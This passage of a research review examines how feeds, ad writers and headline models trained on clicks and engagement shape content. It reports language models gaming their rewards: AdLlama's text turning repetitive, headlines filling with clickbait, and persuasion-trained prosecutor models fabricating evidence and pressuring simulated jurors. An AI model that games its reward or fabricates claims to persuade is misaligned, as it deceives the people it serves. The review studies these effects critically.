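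A third experiment tested what happens when people choose from a biased ranking. The researchers had 757 white men choose films in a rush, with the films shown either in random order or as ranked by the recommender trained on rushed choices from Experiment 2. The own-group preference was less than 1 percentage point with the random order and about 4 points with the recommender's. Agan and colleagues call this a double penalty, because people see fewer out-group recommendations near the top and may also be less likely to choose the ones they see. A summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute describes a cycle that intensifies as algorithms learn from choices they have already influenced. The experiments did not test this cycle, because none of them retrained a recommender on such choices.

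### News Feed and People You May Know

Facebook's News Feed algorithm ranks posts, including those by a user's friends, while People You May Know ranks potential friends. Reacting to a post is a minor decision, and adding a friend is usually a bigger one. In a survey of 300 people, respondents reported deliberating more about adding friends on all nine measures, though the overall difference was modest, at 0.22 standard deviations. Agan and colleagues expected News Feed to be more biased than People You May Know because it learns from more automatic behavior.

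In 2020 the researchers asked US Facebook users to share their screens on a video call and scroll through the first 60 posts in their feeds. The users rated each post by a person from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"). An interviewer recorded the post's position in the feed and the poster's apparent race, so the researchers could compare the ranking with the users' stated preferences. For People You May Know, users rated how familiar each suggested person was. The researchers repeated the study in India, where they defined groups by religion and mainly compared Hindus and Muslims.

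The table shows how many slots higher own-group items appeared than out-group items with the same rating.

| Country and algorithm | Users | Items | Own-group advantage | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, News Feed | 662 | 28,747 | 1.2 slots | 0.8 to 1.6 |
| US, People You May Know | 436 | 25,593 | −0.2 slots | −0.7 to 0.2 |
| India, News Feed | 183 | 7,864 | 1.1 slots | 0.3 to 1.9 |
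| India, People You May Know | 172 | 10,880 | 0.2 slots | −0.5 to 0.8 |

In the US, News Feed placed a post 1.7 slots higher when the user's rating of how much they wanted to see it was one standard deviation higher. Coming from someone of the user's own race therefore raised a post about 70 percent as much as that increase in rating did. Yet users gave own-group and out-group posts almost the same ratings on average.

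A gap of 1.2 slots among 60 posts is small, but it can matter near the top, because users often read only the first few posts. In the US, own-group posts were 2.2 percentage points more likely to be among the first ten (the average probability was 18 percent). In India the difference was 0.7 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

Agan and colleagues also looked for a double penalty on Facebook. They report that own-group posts made up 45 percent of the posts users most wanted to see, 50.5 percent of the first ten posts in the feed, and 60 percent of the posts users had recently liked, reacted to or commented on. But these percentages seem to be calculated from different sets of posts. If only posts by people are counted, own-group posts made up about 63 percent of the first ten, judging by the paper's other figures. By that measure, users' reactions were no more biased than the ranking,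 so the evidence for a double penalty on Facebook is weak.

### Other explanations for the difference

The two Facebook algorithms differ in more than how deliberately users make the choices used to train them. News Feed mostly ranks posts by people the user already knows, while People You May Know suggests new connections and may depend heavily on mutual friends. Agan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't see how either algorithm works and that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of automatic behavior. Kleinberg and Mullainathan attribute the bias to automatic behavior based on both the Facebook comparison and the laboratory results, but only Experiment 1 in the laboratory clearly shows time pressure increasing bias in people's choices.

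Close relationships could also explain some of the News Feed gap. People may react more to posts by those they are closest to, who may also be more likely to share their race. In a smaller sample of 6,525 posts, own-group posts by people outside the family still ranked about 1.2 slots higher than comparable out-group posts. Family ties are therefore an unlikely explanation, but close friendships could still matter.

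The finding of no bias in People You May Know has limits too. The researchers compared positions within the first 60 suggestions, so they would have missed any bias in who reached the first 60. The US sample was unusual, with an average age of 27, more than twice as many women as men, and a large share of Asian users. When the researchers reweighted it to match the US population, the News Feed gap stayed at 1.2 slots, but the estimate for People You May Know rose to 0.35 slots, with a margin of error wide enough to include a gap as large as News Feed's. In India, the estimates for the two algorithms differ by about one slot, which is roughly the margin of error for that difference.

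Users may also have given socially acceptable ratings because an interviewer was watching their screens. Agan and colleagues reply that users did not know the study was about race, and that none of the 50 people they asked guessed it. They also argue that users would have had to keep a tally across 60 posts to hide a bias, and that the same pressure should have affected the ratings for People You May Know. The most convincing reply is that users did not know the study's purpose. A user could hide a bias without a tally by rating each out-group post a little too generously. People You May Know is a poor comparison because users rated familiarity there, and had little reason to lie about whom they recognized.

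Even honest ratings are an imperfect guide to considered judgment. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) cites the Facebook findings but warns against relying entirely on stated preferences instead of behavior, because people often can't explain why they prefer something. This is less of a problem for the audit, which asked people only how much they wanted to see a post. But they rated the posts while scrolling through dozens of them, so their ratings were probably more deliberate than clicks but not fully considered.

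### Later evidence

Other research on time pressure and discrimination is mixed. *Understanding mechanisms behind discrimination using diffusion decision modeling* reports that discrimination fell when people were asked to deliberate more. *A Suppression Justification Approach to Prejudice in Resume Screening* reports a study where more prejudiced participants were less willing to invite Dutch-Moroccan applicants, but only under high time pressure or in workplaces relatively unfriendly to diversity. A second study, with 255 participants, did not replicate this result.

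The researchers have planned a larger version of their film experiment. Their trial registration, *Automating Automaticity* (Agan et al., 2025), has the same title as the original paper and describes two comparisons, each with 1,600 white men. One gives rushed participants five minutes and the other gives them one minute, because the researchers do not know how much time pressure makes people choose automatically. Each comparison can reliably detect an increase in own-group preference of 2.1 percentage points, about the size of the effect in Experiment 1. The registration, last updated in July 2025, contains no results. EconPapers' *Details about Sendhil Mullainathan*, updated in October 2026, lists the original study only as a 2023 working paper.

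### Correcting for automatic choices

Agan and colleagues describe in more detail two remedies that Kleinberg and Mullainathan also suggest: surveying a small sample of users, and comparing more and less automatic behaviors. A company can use the survey answers to train a model that predicts which kinds of post people click on less than their answers would suggest, and then rank those posts higher. The model can use any recorded feature that separates clicks from stated preferences, so the company does not have to decide in advance which groups might face bias.

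To compare behaviors, a company needs to know how automatic each one is. In a survey of 576 adults, people said they considered some actions on a platform much more carefully than others. Suppose users like posts from one group 6 percentage points less often than posts from another, and comment on them 5 percentage points less often. If liking scores 3 for automaticity in a survey and commenting scores 2, extending a straight line through these results predicts a gap of 3 percentage points for a fully deliberate choice, which would score 0. The company would then treat half of the gap in likes as automatic bias and the other half as preference. This estimate requires a straight-line trend and accurate automaticity scores. Agan and colleagues presented both corrections as illustrations and tested neither.

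## Twitter: ranking by engagement and ranking by what users say they want

Agan and colleagues only proposed using surveys to correct a feed, but researchers who audited Twitter in 2023 came closer to trying it. They compared the tweets Twitter's algorithm picked for users with the newest tweets from the accounts those users followed. They then re-ranked both sets by what the users said they wanted to see.

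### How feeds came to rank by engagement

Many social media feeds used to show the newest posts first. Instagram and Twitter switched to ranking posts by predicted engagement in 2016, and Reddit followed in 2021. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) traces such changes through company statements, leaked documents and a workshop with people from seven platforms. Platforms have a commercial reason to rank by engagement. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users feeds that were close to chronological in 2020, the time those users spent fell by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram over the next three months.

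Platforms have also changed which kinds of engagement they reward. In 2012 YouTube began ranking videos by a combination of clicks and watch time instead of clicks alone. A click shows only that a title or thumbnail worked, while watch time also depends on the video. Clicks fell at first, but in the long run more people kept coming back. Around 2018 Facebook reorganized its feed around "meaningful social interactions", a goal that, as the name suggests, favored contact between people over passive viewing. It surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and users who had gone without it for six months. Leaked internal analyses found that the political and health posts with the most engagement were often low quality. In 2021 Facebook stopped boosting political posts based on predicted comments and shares.

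Platforms now typically predict how likely a user is to take each of several actions, multiply each probability by a weight, and add up the results:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

In April 2023 Twitter's algorithm used ten such predictions, including one of whether the user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*). A predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*). At that weight, a 2 percent chance of a reply adds more than five times as much to the score as a 10 percent chance of a like.

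In 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that people engage more with a post the closer it comes to breaking the site's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

In February 2026 the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because features such as infinite scroll could push people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the finding "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July, in another preliminary finding, the Commission accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to get users hooked and told it to disable infinite scrolling (Associated Press, 2026, *Facebook and Instagram ordered to dismantle design features EU calls addictive*). Both findings concern features of the apps, so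 they don't establish which signals the ranking algorithms optimized.

### The Twitter audit

In February 2023 Milli and colleagues used a website for paid online tasks to recruit 806 people in the US who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Participants installed a browser extension that saved the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them and covered the page so that they couldn't read the tweets in advance. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. They left out advertisements.

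Participants then answered questions about both sets of tweets, mixed in random order. They rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed, and how strongly the tweet made them feel each emotion. If they considered a tweet political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and how it made them feel about people on the left and right. For every tweet, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter (yes, no or indifferent). According to an earlier version of the paper by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), the survey took about 30 minutes and paid $10. People could take part up to four times, which produced 1,730 usable surveys.

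The table shows how the engagement timeline differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 | +0.31 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 | +0.18 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.38 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | −0.02 (not significant) |
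| Partisanship | +0.24 | – |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 | – |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 | – |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 | – |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

These standard deviations describe how much users' averages differ from one another, so they can make a change look larger than it would seem to a reader. On a scale from 0 (not at all angry) to 4 (extremely angry), the average tweet's anger rose from 0.35 to 0.55, and the average political tweet's from 1.13 to 1.44. Another early version of the paper, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that 62 percent of the political tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm expressed anger and 46 percent were hostile to the other side, compared with 52 and 38 percent in the chronological timeline. The results were similar when the researchers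 had GPT-4 rather than readers label the tweets.

The researchers expected the algorithm to make people happier and less angry, because companies test whether their rankings bring users back. Instead, readers felt more of all four emotions.

Overall, people wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, but they wanted its political tweets less than the chronological ones. The two timelines contained about the same number of political tweets, so people must have preferred the algorithm's non-political tweets. The differences were small. If yes counts as 1, indifferent as 0 and no as −1, political tweets averaged 0.52 in the chronological timeline and 0.47 in the algorithm's. People still wanted more of the algorithm's political tweets than they rejected.

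Exploitation would require a measure of quick reactions to rise while considered judgment stayed flat or fell. Twitter's experiments found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithmic timeline. For tweets in general, stated preference also rose a little, which looks more like users gaining little from the extra time than like exploitation. The political tweets fit the pattern better, but Twitter's experiments measured time spent with whole timelines, and the audit did not test whether people engaged more with the particular political tweets they wanted less.

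The median tweet in the engagement timeline had 744 likes and was 15 hours old, while the median tweet in the chronological timeline had 39 likes and was an hour and a half old. News organizations such as Reuters dominated the chronological timeline because they post often. Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared far more often than anyone else in the engagement timeline. The newsletter Platformer reported at the time that Twitter had artificially boosted his tweets, which he denied. The algorithm may therefore have promoted some tweets for reasons that had little to do with predicted engagement.

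### Re-ranking the tweets by stated preference

Milli and colleagues next built a third timeline for each person from the ten tweets that the person most wanted to see among the twenty or so in the survey, breaking ties at random. Choosing tweets this way is bound to raise stated preference. Compared with Twitter's timeline, the new one also contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, less partisanship and less hostility between political sides.

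Almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, but hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Compared with Twitter's timeline, the new one did not significantly change how readers felt about either side.

People may also have wanted the algorithm's political tweets less because more of them came from the other side. Those tweets made up 16 percent of the political tweets shown by Twitter's algorithm, compared with 11 percent in the chronological timeline. The share from people's own side was nearly the same, at 50 percent compared with 48 percent. People may have objected to the opinions as much as to the anger.

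On Facebook, ranking by users' ratings would have reduced the feed's advantage for people of the user's own race or religion. But on Twitter, ranking by stated preference showed people a larger share of posts from their own political side. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty is partly deliberate and not just a snap reaction. If so, a feed that perfectly followed users' considered judgment could still confirm what they already believe. This may be bad for public debate, but it would not show that the ranking was wrong about what users want.

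This drawback may also be avoidable. Users had only three possible answers about each tweet, so many tweets had the same score, and the researchers tried breaking ties in favor of tweets without hostility. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. The timelines still matched stated preferences equally well, because the tied tweets were equally wanted. A platform would also have far more than twenty tweets to choose from, including more civil ones from the other side. But nobody used the re-ranked timelines, so their effect on time spent is unknown.

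### Whether asking people reveals their considered judgment

The survey answers were only slightly more deliberate than clicks. Participants answered ten questions about each tweet, or fourteen if it was political. The survey took 30 minutes and covered about 18 tweets, so participants had roughly 7 to 10 seconds per answer, including the time to read the tweet. The question about wanting to see a tweet also seems to have come last, so someone who had just rated a tweet as angry and hostile may have been less inclined to say they wanted more like it.

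The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. Participants in a workshop organized by Cunningham and colleagues said that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" often get quite different answers. Most people choose 4 or 5 out of 5 when asked whether a post was worth their time, because the question sets such a low bar. Companies can also pick a question for the answers it produces. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

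People's settings are no clearer a guide to what they want. According to a 2021 Meta document quoted in a lawsuit by Massachusetts, only 0.72 percent of people hid like counts on posts when they had to turn the setting on themselves. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35 percent left them hidden. Neither figure shows what people would choose after thinking about it.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) used a more careful way of asking people what they want. Young adults had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react to them. They then divided ten coins among the posts according to what they would want in an ideal feed. The researchers recorded a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news but gave that kind of content no more than one coin. People can say yes to everything in an ordinary survey, but not when they have to divide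 a fixed number of coins. However, an even split would give each post only 1.25 coins, so one coin doesn't necessarily mean that a post was unwelcome.

*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes feeds based on interviews about what people wanted. Participants preferred these to a baseline feed 48 percent of the time and preferred the baseline 29 percent. When people set up their feeds through a structured form, the result was nearly even, at 33 to 28 percent. The same wishes can apparently lead to a better or worse feed depending on how people express them.

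Another approach is to ask people about their values instead of about individual posts. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system that re-ranks posts from X (formerly Twitter) using answers to a 57-item questionnaire. Epstein and colleagues audited X's own algorithm by surveying 715 US users about their values in 2024 and having a language model label the values expressed in posts, such as tradition, caring and conformity to rules. People mostly followed accounts that shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. But among posts from those accounts, the algorithm tended to promote those expressing values people ranked lower (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication it disappeared for Republicans.

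The researchers suspect that replies are responsible. Posts that people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of the actions recorded, but if each counts 27 times as much as any other action, they account for about two-thirds of the total weight. People who reply to argue with a post may therefore see more posts to argue with. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the evidence on individual behavior comes from just 961 actions by 149 people.

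The result also complicates the advice to trust slower behaviors over faster ones. Replying takes more effort than liking, but likes were the better guide to people's values. Agan and colleagues' proposed correction treats comments as the more considered signal. A company that did the same with replies could make its feed worse.

### Survey answers and quality scores in live feeds

Few users answer surveys, so a platform has to predict what everyone else would say. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already did this for questions about individual posts. One reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with actual answers, so they explained only about 4 percent of the variation. Cunningham and colleagues report several tests of such predictions and of quality scores, which rate a post regardless of who sees it.

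| Change to the ranking | Effect on content or survey answers | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2020: added predicted "worth your time" answers for political posts | 12% fewer views of misinformation over 15 days | – |
| Facebook, 2022: added predictions based on negative feedback, such as closing a post | "Worth your time" answers up 3.3%; inflammatory viral content down 8 to 10% | – |
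| Facebook, from 2019: removed some quality scores, including one for clickbait | – | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after one month; overall activity lower after two years |
| YouTube: ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | – | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks; higher than in a comparison group after three months |

In the last two tests, the early results were misleading. Companies usually decide whether to launch a feature after one or two weeks, when clickbait still appears to be helping. After a longer wait, the companies could see some of the harm in their users' behavior without asking them anything. Return visits provide this kind of evidence in Agarwal and colleagues' model.

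Several platforms said at least one of their survey predictions correlated with whether users stayed long term, but Cunningham and colleagues found no clear public evidence of this. Overall satisfaction is also hard to change. Facebook's move to meaningful social interactions raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5 percent. Changes to ranking usually shift broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations, an effect most experiments are too small to detect.

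### Changing people's feeds for weeks or months

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 US users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and had no significant effect on reported well-being. This is weak evidence that the algorithm exploits quick reactions, because well-being rarely responds to changes in ranking and is not a judgment of the feed.

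The algorithm also moved these people's political opinions in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, and switching it off for others did not move opinions back. This seems to be partly because people kept following conservative activists they had started following while using the algorithm. The chronological timelines in the Twitter audit therefore partly reflect the algorithm's past recommendations, not only users' deliberate choices.

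On Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, researchers randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, another was chronological, and a third limited the influence of extreme and very frequent posters. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that the engagement feed contained about 37 percent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and almost 80 percent more afterward. After the election, users of the engagement feed also enjoyed Bluesky less than users of the third feed did, but they did not post, like or share significantly more than the other groups.

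*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with 9,386 people over six months. A browser extension changed what participants saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. Some feeds promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. Others added reliable news, posts that challenged political stereotypes, or posts likely to appeal to both parties. On average, the new feeds reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. Hostility between political sides fell by about 0.03 standard deviations.

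The researchers don't know why X was different. Stafford speculates in *Another algorithm is possible* that X's feed had become so infuriating that users found a calmer one a relief. If so, X's ranking wasn't even maximizing the time people spent there. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences with the new feeds, by 0.04 standard deviations. Like feeds chosen for engagement, feeds chosen for the good of society can go against users' wishes. Most of the decline came from the feeds that added news or challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that people may find such posts unpleasant, or that the added posts displaced others they valued. The feed that promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage reduced political hostility without a statistically significant decline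 in people's experience.

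## Meta's advertising model trained on clicks

Facebook's and Twitter's ranking algorithms can promote an enraging post only if somebody has written one, but a language model trained on the same signal can write one itself. The model can also drift toward any wording that scores well, including wording unlike anything people have responded to before, where the score is least reliable. Ranking algorithms are less prone to this because they score real posts, which usually resemble the ones they learned from.

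Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reports that a new model for selecting ads on Instagram raised conversions, such as purchases, by 3 percent among targeted users and raised the click-through rate (clicks divided by the number of times an ad was shown) by 5 percent. Another Meta model, AdLlama, writes the text of ads. Meta's researchers trained it on clicks and described it in 2025.

### How Meta trained AdLlama

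Advertisers on Facebook can use a tool that suggests new versions of their ad text, and they choose which versions to run. The model behind the tool was originally trained to imitate examples of rewritten ads. People wrote some of the examples and a larger language model wrote the others, following instructions such as "make clear" or "pose as a question". This training included no data on which ads people clicked.

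For AdLlama, the researchers collected about 7 million pairs of ads that differed only in their main text, using records from an older feature that let advertisers enter several handwritten versions of the same ad. Restaurant ads and real estate ads attract clicks at very different rates, whatever their wording, so comparing versions of the same ad gives a better measure of the wording's effect. Each version had appeared at least 2,000 times, so a pair reflects the behavior of thousands of people instead of one rater's opinion.

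Even so, the pairs did not come from a controlled experiment. The older feature automatically looked for the version that drew the best response, so the two versions in a pair may have reached somewhat different people. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025) describes a related problem, in which outside factors such as time trends influence both what a company writes and how people respond.

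The researchers fitted a reward model to the pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, treating the version with the higher click-through rate as the winner. On new pairs, the reward model picked the winner about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They then used policy optimization to train the language model to maximize the average of

r(x, y) − β × KL(new model, original model) − α × length(y)

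Here x is the prompt containing the advertiser's text, y is the new version, and r is the reward model's score for it. The second term is the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. The third term subtracts α points for every token (a word or part of a word) in the new version. The researchers added it because the model tended to write longer and longer text, a problem that developers of chat models also face.

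If α were 0.01, a version with 50 extra tokens would lose half a point, so its reward would have to be at least half a point higher to offset the penalty. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a half-point advantage in reward means a predicted 62 percent chance of drawing more clicks than the shorter version.

Even with the penalties, the paper's appendix reports, the text became irrelevant or repetitive after a certain point in training, while the reward kept rising. The researchers attribute this to reward hacking. They used a small number of human ratings and a second reward model, trained on different data, to choose a version of the model from before the decline. Facebook users therefore did not see the repetitive text that further training on predicted clicks produced.

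### The ten-week trial

Meta randomly assigned 34,849 advertisers to use either AdLlama or the latest imitation model for ten weeks. Together they created about 640,000 ad variations. AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7 percent (p = 0.0296), from roughly 3.1 to 3.3 percent, or about two more clicks for every thousand times an ad appeared. The standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from under 1 percent to about 13 percent, so AdLlama probably helped, but how much is uncertain. These figures adjust for differences between advertisers, such as past click-through rates, budgets and industries. Without the adjustments, the gain was about 13 percent.

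Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 percent more variations, an average of 19.9 compared with 16.8, though they did not create significantly more ads. The researchers interpret this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. The extra variations also complicate the main result, because if Facebook favors whichever variation performs best, having more to choose from could raise clicks even if the average suggestion were no better.

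The trial measured clicks, the number of times ads appeared, and how many ads and variations advertisers created. It did not measure whether readers bought anything, were glad they had clicked or felt misled. The researchers call clicks a proxy for purchases, but clicks can rise or fall without purchases changing. A vague promise may attract curious people who leave as soon as they see the product, while a clear price may put off people who would never have bought it. The model may therefore have learned to exploit quick reactions, but the trial did not test this.

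Companies can measure at least some of what happens after a click. *Creative4U* (2025) describes a model that selects ad images for Taobao, a large Chinese shopping site. In a month-long trial against an existing method, it raised the click-through rate by 2.4 percent and the conversion rate by 0.96 percent. If the conversion rate is, as usual, the share of clicks that lead to a purchase, the extra clicks came with extra purchases. Purchases are still an imperfect measure of considered judgment, because people can regret what they buy.

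Other researchers have trained models to write ads that attract clicks. *Reinforcing Pretrained Models for Generating Attractive Text Advertisements* describes a system that Microsoft deployed in Bing, and *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) defines success as drawing more clicks than an ad written by a person. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026), the best ad written with the help of a predictive model drew 45.1 percent more engagement than the best human-written one. That figure compares the winners of a test with 50 options, and luck often accounts for part of a winner's lead. But the experiment helps explain how a reward model as inaccurate as AdLlama's could be useful. The predictive model was too unreliable to identify the best ad, but it helped produce stronger candidates, which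 a live test could then compare.

### Headline models and clickbait

Research on headlines shows more clearly what a model learns from clicks, because much of it uses public data from Upworthy, a US website known for viral stories. Between January 2013 and April 2015, Upworthy tested different headlines and images for the same article on randomly chosen visitors. According to *LOLA* (2024), the data cover about 150,000 combinations of headline and image. On average, each was shown about 3,570 times and clicked 54 times.

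*How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (2024) calls the Upworthy data clickbait by definition, because the site was trying to maximize clicks, and says Upworthy shaped much of what people now recognize as clickbait style. That style typically includes two-sentence headlines, lists, unusual punctuation and very emotional language. Negative words also drew more clicks, and sad words worked better than angry or frightening ones, according to Nieman Lab's *Negative words in news headlines generate more clicks*.

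Researchers trained a language model on these tests in the usual way, with direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model using pairs of winners and losers without a separate reward model. *From What Works to Why It Works* reports that the share of the model's headlines containing the word "shocking" rose from 0.7 to 43.7 percent, and that the headlines became more exaggerated and used a narrower vocabulary. Sudhir's slides on the same research, *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (2026), report that clickbait phrases became 10 to 25 times more common.

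These headlines might not even attract more clicks. Upworthy's tests measured responses to "shocking" when few headlines used it, and the word would probably lose its effect if nearly half of them did. Many of the individual results are also unreliable. Sudhir illustrates the power of wording with two headlines about the death penalty, one of which had a click-through rate 38 percent higher than the other. But they received 26 and 19 clicks, each from about 3,000 views, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

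Sudhir's remedy is to teach the model why some headlines work. A language model proposes reasons why one headline beat another, and the researchers keep the reasons that improve its headlines across the whole dataset and include them in the training. Human evaluators preferred the resulting headlines to those from ordinary training by 38 to 31.5 percent, and the resulting headlines contained less clickbait and exaggeration. Penalizing clickbait directly did not improve every measure at once.

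This is evidence that a model can learn something better from the same clicks than to use a few attention-grabbing words. It is weaker evidence that readers benefit, partly because headlines work when they open a "curiosity gap" by withholding something the reader wants to know, and clickbait does the same. A better test would ask people, after they read the article, whether it delivered what the headline promised.

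Earlier researchers had similar problems. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Clickbait?*, trained a scorer to distinguish headlines that had attracted many comments from plain machine-written summaries, then used its score as a reward. Maximizing the score produced unnatural phrases instead of sensational headlines. Balancing the reward against imitation of existing headlines worked better. People judged 60.8 percent of the resulting headlines sensational, which was the goal, but this figure doesn't measure their accuracy. *Attractive or Faithful?* (2020) added faithfulness to the article as a second goal. It used comments to measure popularity because only news platforms had access to click-through rates.

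A second goal can also protect something other than accuracy, though someone still has to decide in advance what to protect. In *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025) trained models to make news articles more engaging while keeping the publisher's preferred political slant. According to a summary of their work, baseline language models made polarization worse.

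### Models tuned to win an audience

Live click tests are slow, and only companies with many users can run them, so some researchers use language models in place of a live audience. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026), for instance, gives a model pairs of Upworthy headlines and has it describe the kind of reader whose clicks produced the winners. Models given these descriptions then predict which headlines will win.

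In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to please a simulated audience. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. The audience was GPT-4o mini playing 20 characters. *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment* traces these characters to popular films. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages, the audience voted, and the model trained on the winner. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check the messages for problems.

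The table shows how often GPT-4o found each problem before and after training with text feedback. The last two columns show the average relative change across both models and both kinds of training, first with the film characters and then with an audience described only by traits such as age, education and income.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama | Average change, film characters | Average change, demographic profiles |
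|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% | +29% | +18% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% | +25% | 0% |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% | +10% | +19% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% | +71% | +9% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behavior in social media posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% | +22% | −6% |

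The paper's abstract reports a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation on social media, alongside a 7.5 percent boost in engagement. Both figures are for Qwen, whose disinformation rate rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. Llama's rate fell by 29 percent under the same training. The 7.5 percent boost means the audience preferred the trained model's posts to the original model's 57.5 percent of the time.

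The abstract also combines results from different training runs by pairing a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing. The version of Llama that gained 6.3 points had a 5.7 percent rise in misrepresentation. The 14 percent rise came from the version trained with text feedback, which gained 5.9 points.

El and Zou tested that second version on real people, who preferred its product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent), close to what the simulation predicted. This would suggest exploitation if the descriptions had also become less accurate, but it is doubtful that they did. GPT-4o checked the descriptions three times, and in two of the checks it flagged the same share before and after training, 2.54 percent. The whole increase comes from the other check. The human test also did not cover campaign statements or social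 media posts, where some of the problems grew more. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might notice and punish fabrications that a simulated audience would miss.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a much larger effect with stronger training. Their models played prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, using a fixed list of evidence, and another language model played the juror. The reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror's belief moved toward conviction. Before training, the smaller of the two main models raised a skeptical juror's probability of conviction from 10 percent to 59 percent on average. After 100 training steps, that figure was 96 percent. The number of invented claims also rose, from about one per trial to more than six.

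The tactics most strongly associated with success included fabrication, misrepresentation and pressure on the juror, but also some honest tactics, such as appeals to logic. The models were rewarded for success whether or not the tactic was honest. As training went on, they also became worse at recognizing claims they had made up, so not every false claim was a deliberate lie.

However, the juror's reactions may differ from a person's. The trained models used lines such as "I urge you to update your belief", which might work better on a language model that has to report a number than on a human juror. The experiment shows that rewarding persuasion alone can teach a model to fabricate, but it doesn't show that people would fall for the same tactics.

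Wei and colleagues also tried to prevent this by training the models to detect fabrications, but that did not reliably make them more honest. They got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by combining instructions about acceptable tactics, a few honest examples and a reward penalty for dishonest tactics.

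## Chatbots trained on hearts and thumbs-up

Meta has also trained its chatbot, Meta AI, on users' reactions. Users can press and hold on a reply to add a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta built a reward model to predict these hearts, trained new versions of the chatbot to earn them, and tested those versions on live users. Developers more often train chatbots on the choices of paid annotators who follow written guidelines, but the Meta researchers argue that annotators may not share users' priorities.

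### Why Meta chose hearts

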